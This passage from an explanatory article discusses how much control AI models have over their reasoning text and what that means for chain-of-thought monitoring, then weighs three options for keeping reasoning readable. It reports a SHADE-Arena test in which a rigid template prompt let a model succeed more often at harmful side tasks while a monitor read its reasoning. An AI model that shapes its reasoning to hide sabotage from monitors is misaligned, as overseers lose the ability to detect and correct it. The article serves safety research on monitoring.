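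These results were reassuring in March, but Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra have since scored above 60 per cent. Part of the increase may come from better prompts. Anthropic used a prompt from the UK AI Security Institute that brought out much more control in Mythos 5 than OpenAI's original prompt did. The March figures may therefore have been too low, although OpenAI had searched for better prompts and the ones it found didn't work well on new kinds of instruction.

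Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena's harmful side tasks to test what this control could do. With normal prompts, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. An automated search found a prompt that made the model fill in a rigid template as it reasoned, which left no room to discuss the side task. Its success rate rose to 9.2 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent when the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, so the template removed much of the benefit of reading the reasoning.

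The template is an extreme form of tidy reasoning, and it suggests that requiring a fixed, readable format could make monitoring worse if the format has no place for what a monitor needs to see.

Readable reasoning is more trustworthy when a model has little control over its reasoning text, because the model probably couldn't have written it for show. As that control increases, readable text becomes weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, even if the model never tries to deceive anyone.

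### Three practical options

A developer who wants people to understand a model can train only its final answers for clarity. Graders should then see only the answer, so that no reward acts directly on the reasoning. This probably reduces accuracy only slightly, as Opus 5.5's clearer writing suggests. The main risk is that habits spread from answers to reasoning. Redwood Research notes that researchers have already observed this and thinks it may matter more than accidentally grading a small amount of reasoning. Developers can check for it by measuring hint disclosure before and after the training. They should also expect clear answers to leave out a lot, as happened in Young's experiment.

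Another option is to leave the reasoning unchanged and have a separate model summarise it for readers. The summariser can aim for clarity without changing how the first model reasons, provided nobody uses the summary's score to train the first model. This takes extra computation and introduces another source of error. If a model mentions a hint in 88 of 100 cases and the summariser keeps 70 per cent of those mentions, readers will see about 62 mentions. The summariser also cannot restore a step the model never wrote. Monitors therefore still need the original text, and developers should test the summariser by checking whether known errors and admissions appear in its summaries.

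The third option is to accept rough reasoning text and rely on AI monitors to read it. Mythos 5's SHADE-Arena results are encouraging, because a monitor that could read its dense reasoning detected almost all sabotage. But the results cover only 24 tasks, and a plan to sabotage something is easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in a proof.

Rough text is also hard for people to audit, so they have to trust the monitor's interpretation. If the shorthand keeps drifting, monitors may eventually become unable to interpret it too. Developers can check for this by regularly asking people and older models to explain samples of the text, as long as they don't use the results as a reward.
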